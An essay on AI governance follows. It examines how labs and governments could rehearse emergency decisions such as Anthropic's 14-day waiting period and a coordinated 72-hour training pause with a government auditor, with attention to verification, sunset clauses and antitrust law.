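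The pandemic therefore increased skill and reduced legitimacy, at least in those states. The loss of legitimacy later threatened the skill as well. In August 2025 the US health department, led by Robert F. Kennedy Jr., a longtime critic of vaccines, cancelled 22 projects worth nearly $500 million to develop vaccines using mRNA, the technique behind the fastest COVID-19 vaccines. People who know how to act quickly may be of little use if politicians take away their authority and budget.

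For AI, the closest equivalent would be a costly pause that leads Congress to prohibit such pauses. It would probably annoy fewer people than the pandemic restrictions did, since halting a training run closes no schools and most people would not notice. But companies and investors would lose money, and a small group with large losses can often organise more easily than millions of people with small ones. Withdrawing a popular model would also affect ordinary users.

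The state laws were also a reaction to orders that had disrupted daily life for months, not to small preparatory measures. They are evidence against practising with decisions that impose heavy burdens on people who see no reason for them. Such a decision could provoke a law against the later one it was meant to prepare for.

### When the first step is also the last

A modest measure can reduce support for a stronger one. David Hagmann, Emily Ho and George Loewenstein (2019) tested this in six experiments, reported in *Nudging out support for a carbon tax*. They asked people about a carbon tax and about a much weaker policy that would sign households up for green energy unless they opted out. People were less likely to support the tax when the weaker policy was also available. The researchers think the weaker policy gave people false hope that the problem could be solved painlessly.

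Anthropic's 14-day waiting period could have the same effect. Lifland estimates that a wait of 60 to 90 days would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months, while a 14-day wait would delay it by about two weeks if the lab kept it up throughout. If Congress chose 14 days because a leading lab had shown that it was practical, it would get about a quarter of the delay. Companies that wanted to do less would also have an obvious figure to agree on.

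But weak first steps don't always prevent stronger ones later. In the Montreal Protocol of 1987, governments agreed to halve their use of the main chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. Three years later they agreed to phase the chemicals out entirely, and in 1992 they brought the deadline forward. The treaty required regular scientific reviews, which gave governments a set time to consider whether they had done enough. Substitutes for the chemicals also became available, which made the stricter limits easier to accept, but nobody has an equally convenient substitute for a more capable AI model.

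Hagmann and colleagues also found that support for the tax recovered when they told people how little the weaker policy would achieve and made the tax seem less costly. People still liked the weaker policy. Amodei has partly followed this approach by proposing a much longer wait for everyone and saying that Anthropic's own wait could get longer. According to Mowshowitz, he also wants a federal law to be "a floor rather than a ceiling", with states free to go further in most areas.

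The most serious objection to this strategy is that acting early could make a later crisis harder to handle. A failed practice decision usually wastes some time, but one that replaces a stronger rule leaves everyone less safe than if nobody had practised. The risk is greatest when a law forbids anything stricter than the practised measure. Where people can still tighten the measure, the objection is a reason to state at the start how far it falls short.

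### Rules that fit the wrong technology

Early rules can also outlast the technology they were designed for. In 1986 Congress gave emails less protection once a service had stored them for more than 180 days. Storage was expensive then, so people seldom left messages on a company's computer for that long. Within twenty years, many people kept all their email there, but the 180-day rule stayed in the statute.

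The European Union's AI Act, a newer example, presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risks if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. Soon after the Act became law in 2024, OpenAI released a model that improved its answers by doing more computation while working on each question. The amount of training then became a less reliable guide to what a model could do. The drafters had anticipated this kind of problem and let the European Commission change the threshold without a new law.

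People who want to slow AI down don't yet agree on the best method either. *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags* (elifland and romeo, 2026) weighs two. A compute cap limits the share of a company's computing power it may use to research better models. A deployment lag makes the company use older models for that research, as Anthropic's waiting period does. The paper slightly favours the cap, though it calls a change of mind "very possible" and suggests combining the two. Amodei prefers a third method, blocking models that become dangerously capable without matching improvements in safety.

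Anthropic is practising one of several methods before anyone knows which is best, and that method could become the default because it was tried first. Yet a trial of a few months is a good way to find a method's faults, and a company can drop a trial far more easily than Congress can amend a statute. This risk should limit what institutions make permanent, but it doesn't justify delaying experiments until the technology stabilises, which may not happen before the first serious crisis.

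### Practice that pays

Critics accused OpenAI of seeking publicity with GPT-2, and Anthropic is now open to the same suspicion for delaying its next model. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) describes the delay as the company's first major decision of this kind since its shares began trading. Days before the shares debuted, a coalition organised by the Center for AI Safety had declared that Anthropic was not a safe AI lab, and on the day of the debut more than 100 protesters gathered outside its headquarters. Anthropic badly needed to look responsible, and its share price rose when it announced the delay.

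Practice can work without a good motive. Engineers who learn to secure a model's weights gain the same skill whether the chief executive was thinking of safety or the share price. A profitable measure may also last longer than one that depends on self-sacrifice. But rivals can't infer much from restraint that is profitable or requires little sacrifice.

Industries that regulate themselves have a discouraging record. American chemical companies started a programme called Responsible Care after a gas leak at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people in 1984. Members promised to become safer and pollute less. Andrew King and Michael Lenox (2000) found that members reduced their pollution more slowly than non-members. Shanti Gamper-Rabindran and Stephen Finger (2013) estimated that members' plants released 15.9% more pollution, weighted by toxicity, than they would have outside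 the programme. In its early years, the programme had neither independent inspectors nor real penalties, so a company could benefit from its reputation without making the promised improvements.

A company can also use its experience to influence the law. In October 2026 someone leaked a bill that Anthropic had drafted. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, found it stronger than Trahan's FRONTIER Act in some ways and weaker in others. He thought it was not clearly better than passing nothing, because it would have overridden so much state law. Amodei argued for a federal floor a month later, so the company may have changed its position or been willing to trade state laws for a federal one.

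Legislators still need to hear from companies that have tried a rule, because few others know how it works in practice. They should be more suspicious when a company proposes a rule that it already meets and that would override stricter ones. Amodei asked for a longer wait than Anthropic's own, which counts in his favour.

Self-serving practice defeats the strategy only if outsiders have to rely on the company's own account of what it did. Some of Anthropic's claims are easy to check. Nolan reports that the company is moving more than 100 employees, including several senior leaders, from building models to work such as security and alignment. An embedded evaluator could check a year from now how many of them are still doing that work.

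## How should a practice decision be designed?

The evidence supports seven rules for designing a practice decision. The institution should:

- use the people who would decide in a crisis
- give up something of value
- announce the trigger beforehand
- publish its reasons
- let an outsider review the result
- check the repairs
- set an end date

A lab can follow all seven on its own, but two labs that act together also have to consider antitrust law, which limits what competitors may agree on.

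### People, price and trigger

The skill and trust gained from a practice decision stay mostly with the people who took part, so the people who would decide in an emergency should make it. The Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) has moved in this direction with the Homeland Security Exercise and Evaluation Program (HSEEP), the standard American method for emergency exercises. According to FEMA's *HSEEP Information Sheet* (2020), that year's revision extended the term "senior leaders" from appointed and elected officials to all decision makers. At a lab, that would include the engineer on call at night and whoever manages the cloud contracts. Deputies should practice too, in case the chief executive is on a flight during the emergency.

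The decision should require the lab to give something up, because rivals learn little from restraint that an opportunistic lab would also have shown. As a rough test, if no one inside the company objects, not even the head of sales, the sacrifice is probably too small. The loss should fall more on the lab than on its users, who may otherwise turn against the next intervention.

A lab that announces its trigger in advance can't easily dismiss an inconvenient test result later. But a known threshold also tempts developers to train models to stay just below it. *Coordinated Pausing* suggests keeping the test questions private. Mehta (2026), in *Macro-Prudential AI Governance*, describes a similar problem in banking, where banks manoeuvred around fixed thresholds. He would adjust most requirements gradually, but tighten controls at once when a model crosses a danger level declared beforehand.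 A lab could therefore publish the skill it tests for, the score that triggers action and what that action will be, and leave the questions with an outside tester.

### Reasons, reviewers and repairs

The published reasons should be specific enough to hold the lab to, and should make clear which later cases the decision is and is not meant to cover.

The outside reviewer should measure the response directly, since participants tend to overrate it. METR's work at OpenAI shows that the first things to settle are which dates and systems the reviewer may examine, what the company may remove from the report, and what employees may say without asking permission. The dispute over OpenAI's three dismissals makes it urgent to settle what employees may say.

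Drills most often fall short in fixing the problems they reveal. FEMA's *Homeland Security Exercise and Evaluation Program* (HSEEP, 2020) gives a detailed procedure for this. Organisers set measurable objectives beforehand, and evaluators compare the performance with them. An after-action review, a written account of what went right and wrong, then leads to an improvement plan that gives each fix an owner and a deadline.

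FEMA's training course *IS-45 Continuous Improvement Overview* also calls for assigning someone to track progress and keep the owners accountable. The Tennessee Emergency Management Agency's *Corrective Action Program* adds a system to validate repairs after staff have made them. For a lab, the best validation is to repeat the step that failed. For example, if a cloud company took nine hours to switch off its copy and the lab responded with a new contract clause, someone would need to time another shutdown to see whether the clause had fixed the delay.

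Organizations don't always follow good doctrine. In 2020 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported that FEMA had completed after-action reviews for only 29% of disasters since January 2017. FEMA also lacked a formal way to track whether the problems it identified were fixed. A lab's board could guard against this by refusing to approve another exercise while fixes for serious problems from the last one are overdue.

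### End dates that mean something

A sunset clause ends a rule on a fixed date unless someone renews it. Mehta recommends such clauses for AI oversight, so that officials who inherit emergency powers must justify them again. These clauses have a mixed record. The USA PATRIOT Act of 2001 set 16 surveillance powers to expire in 2005, but Congress made 14 of them permanent in 2006. Richard Kearney's 1990 survey of American states found that 36 had adopted laws requiring agencies to justify their existence periodically, and that about a dozen had since repealed or suspended them. The reviews took a lot of legislators' time.

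An end date can also remove a useful protection, and companies can't plan for a crisis around a protection that may lapse before it. A 2015 law lets companies share information about cyberattacks without antitrust liability. It expired in September 2025, and Congress revived it that November for only a few months. In February 2026 Congress extended it again, but only until the end of September, Cybersecurity Dive reported. Political objections helped delay a longer renewal, according to Roll Call.

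A regulatory sandbox is a temporary arrangement in which a regulator lets companies try something under supervision, often with some rules relaxed. Britain's financial regulator opened an influential one in 2016. Giulio Cornelli and colleagues found in 2020 that firms raised about 15% more capital after entering it. This shows that investors liked the sandbox, but it doesn't show that the regulator learned to write better rules. The US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau ended its version in 2022 after concluding that the program had not encouraged innovation that helped consumers.

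Both tools work better if someone decides in advance what the trial should reveal. A practice decision should have an end date, a review a month before that date, a short list of questions, and a stated default if nobody acts. A waiting period could lapse by default, while a reporting channel that people will need in an emergency should continue.

### A 72-hour rehearsal

The Centre for the Governance of AI, a research institute, proposed coordinated pausing in 2023. The scheme has five steps:

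1. Someone tests a model for dangerous capabilities.
2. If the model fails, its developer stops work on it.
3. Other developers learn of the failure and stop work on similar models.
4. The developer investigates and adds safeguards.
5. Work resumes once the models meet a safety threshold.

*Coordinated Pausing* describes four versions of a coordinated pause: voluntary pauses under public pressure, a contract between developers, separate contracts with a shared auditor, and a legal duty. It presents the shared-auditor version as particularly promising.

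Suppose two companies rehearse that version with a government institute as the auditor. Each company retrains a small model every day to help its staff search internal documents. Pausing this for 72 hours would annoy employees but affect no customers. The companies agree to pause retraining if either model scores above 80% on a harmless puzzle that stands in for a dangerous skill. Each gives the institute several versions of its model, including at least one that can score that high. The institute picks the day within a four-week window, so neither company knows when the pause will come or whose model will cause it.

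**Who is told.** The institute gets the result at 11 p.m. on a Saturday and calls the first company's on-call engineer, who has to reach an executive with authority to stop the work. It then calls the second company. It describes the capability but gives no commercial details, and the companies don't contact each other.

**What stops.** The first company stops retraining its document model. The second has to stop retraining any similar model, but *Coordinated Pausing* doesn't define "similar". The companies therefore have to write a definition for the rehearsal, for example any model with the same purpose and up to three times the training computation. The rehearsal omits the full scheme's other measures, which are halting releases, restricting access to similar models already in use and delaying related publications.

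**How others verify it.** The institute's inspectors compare each company's list of running jobs with its electricity use and cloud bills. But if every company complies, the rehearsal doesn't show whether the inspectors would catch a company that cheated. So an official who takes no part in the inspection tosses a coin for each company, and on heads secretly asks one of its engineers to keep a small training run going. The inspectors then have to name any companies that are still training.

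Inspectors should also check what the company does with the freed computers. Suppose the listed jobs normally use 10,000 chip-hours over three days. If the company cuts this to 400, it has stopped 96% of the listed work. But if it moves 6,000 chip-hours to a similar model that it left off the list, the total falls by only 36%.

**Who permits resumption.** The institute decides when both companies may restart. The first company explains in writing why its model reached the score, changes the model and submits it for another test. *Coordinated Pausing* suggests a stricter standard for restarting than for stopping, so the model might now have to score below 70%. The second company will probably want to restart sooner, because its own model didn't cause the pause. Permission is due at hour 72, but the companies have agreed to wait up to another 24 hours if the institute is late. At hour 73, a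 manager with idle computers will be tempted to restart without permission, though less than in a real crisis.

Mehta proposes judging AI exercises by measures such as the time officials take to assess a report and how widely companies adopt the fix. For this rehearsal, the organisers could publish the following standards beforehand:

| Measurement | What counts as failure |
|---|---|
| Hours from the test result until both companies order a stop | More than 12 |
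| Share of the covered work that actually stops, including work moved elsewhere | Less than 95% |
| Detection of the hidden runs | Inspectors miss one, or report one that doesn't exist |
| Disputes over authority | One remains unresolved at hour 72, or a company restarts without permission |
| Repairs | The same fault appears when the companies repeat the exercise within six months |

The limits are a matter of judgement, but setting them in advance stops the organisers from redefining success afterwards. A dispute alone is not a failure, because finding disputes is one purpose of the exercise. Success would show that the companies and the institute can carry out a short pause. It would provide little evidence about whether they would accept a pause that required major sacrifices, since the companies give up almost nothing in this one, or whether they could sustain a pause for months.

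### Is it legal to practise together?

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust statute, prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts weigh the benefits and harms of most agreements, but they condemn a few kinds automatically, including agreements between competitors to limit output. Felstead (2026) warns in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* that a joint pause could fall into this group. The features that make a pause credible, such as commitments, notification and verification, also help prove that an agreement exists.

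Safety may not be a defence under antitrust law, since the Supreme Court in 1978 rejected engineers' argument that competitive bidding would endanger the public. Felstead finds a shared auditor easier to defend than a contract between labs, though one lab's failed test would still restrict another lab's output. A statute requiring the pause would remove most of the antitrust problem.

The antitrust risk became concrete on 18 September 2026, when four subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google for allegedly agreeing to slow down. Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026) reported that Amodei had asked the government for a "narrow waiver" for some safety conversations, and that Altman had replied that companies didn't need to wait for an exemption. *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) reports that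 the plaintiffs use this exchange as evidence that the companies knew the legal risk. The complaint relies almost entirely on public statements, so two labs that announce a shared trigger and publish their reasons, as good design requires, would give future plaintiffs similar evidence.

Officials have done a little to reduce this uncertainty. The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) withdrew their general guidelines on cooperation between competitors in late 2024, according to Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration*. In February 2026 the two agencies asked for comments on new guidelines, according to ProMarket, a publication on competition policy. On 8 July the department announced that it would resume issuing business review letters, which give companies guidance on conduct they are planning, according to Morrison Foerster's *Better to Ask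 for Permission or Roll the Enforcement Dice?* (2026).

Representative Bob Latta submitted an amendment to the House Rules Committee (2026) in June that would let companies coordinate delays to AI if they notified the attorney general first. On 23 July, he and three colleagues introduced the bipartisan Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act, which has a similar rule. It covers delays meant to reduce listed dangers, including help with weapons and the loss of human control over AI. Companies would have to prove that they had acted in good faith and only for that purpose. Just Security's article, by writers who had developed an earlier proposal for such a law, supports the bill.

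Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield* reported that FTC chair Andrew Ferguson questioned the sincerity of companies that want both regulation and antitrust exemptions. The administration later dismissed the companies' request for an exemption as "moat-digging", an attempt to keep competitors out, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. Most of the antitrust experts consulted in November for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed a formal exemption but saw value in official guidance. One pointed to a long history of industries using safety to justify anticompetitive standards.

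A business review letter suits a rehearsal better than a real emergency. Letters often take months, which is too slow in a crisis but acceptable for an exercise that companies can schedule. A favourable letter about a 72-hour pause could also become a precedent for a longer one, but it would not bind private plaintiffs or state governments. The July bill might fit a rehearsal poorly even if it passed, because companies responding to an invented danger could struggle to prove that they had paused only to reduce a danger.

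### Five other candidates

Labs could start with other practice decisions, most of which don't require agreement with a rival. A rank of 1 means the cheapest or the most like a real crisis.

| Practice decision | Cost | Likeness to a crisis |
|---|---|---|
| Share signs of distillation with rivals | 1 | 5 |
| Switch off a model for 1% of users for an hour, without warning the staff on call | 2 | 4 |
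| Report a real but minor incident to the government and rivals within 24 hours | 3 | 3 |
| Withdraw a minor model within a day because of a real fault | 4 | 1 |
| Halt the largest training run for 48 hours on a planned date | 5 | 2 |

The order is a judgement, and a lab with different customers might change it. American labs accuse Chinese labs of large-scale distillation, which means training a model on the answers of another, in this case the American labs' own. Sharing the warning signs of distillation would benefit every American lab, so it is poor practice for a decision that divides them. Yet even this has been difficult. The head of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, testified that antitrust concerns had kept its members from discussing how to counter distillation, Just Security reported.

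Withdrawing a minor model is the better choice for a lab that can afford only one of the last two. Someone has to decide that the evidence of a fault is good enough, overrule colleagues who disagree, and explain the decision to customers who have lost a service. Halting the largest run would teach engineers how to stop and restart it safely, but it would cost more, and nobody would have to argue about whether the danger is real, because the halt would be planned and nothing would be wrong. Anthropic's 14-day waiting period has the same limitation, since a new model triggers it automatically and nobody has to judge whether there is a fault.
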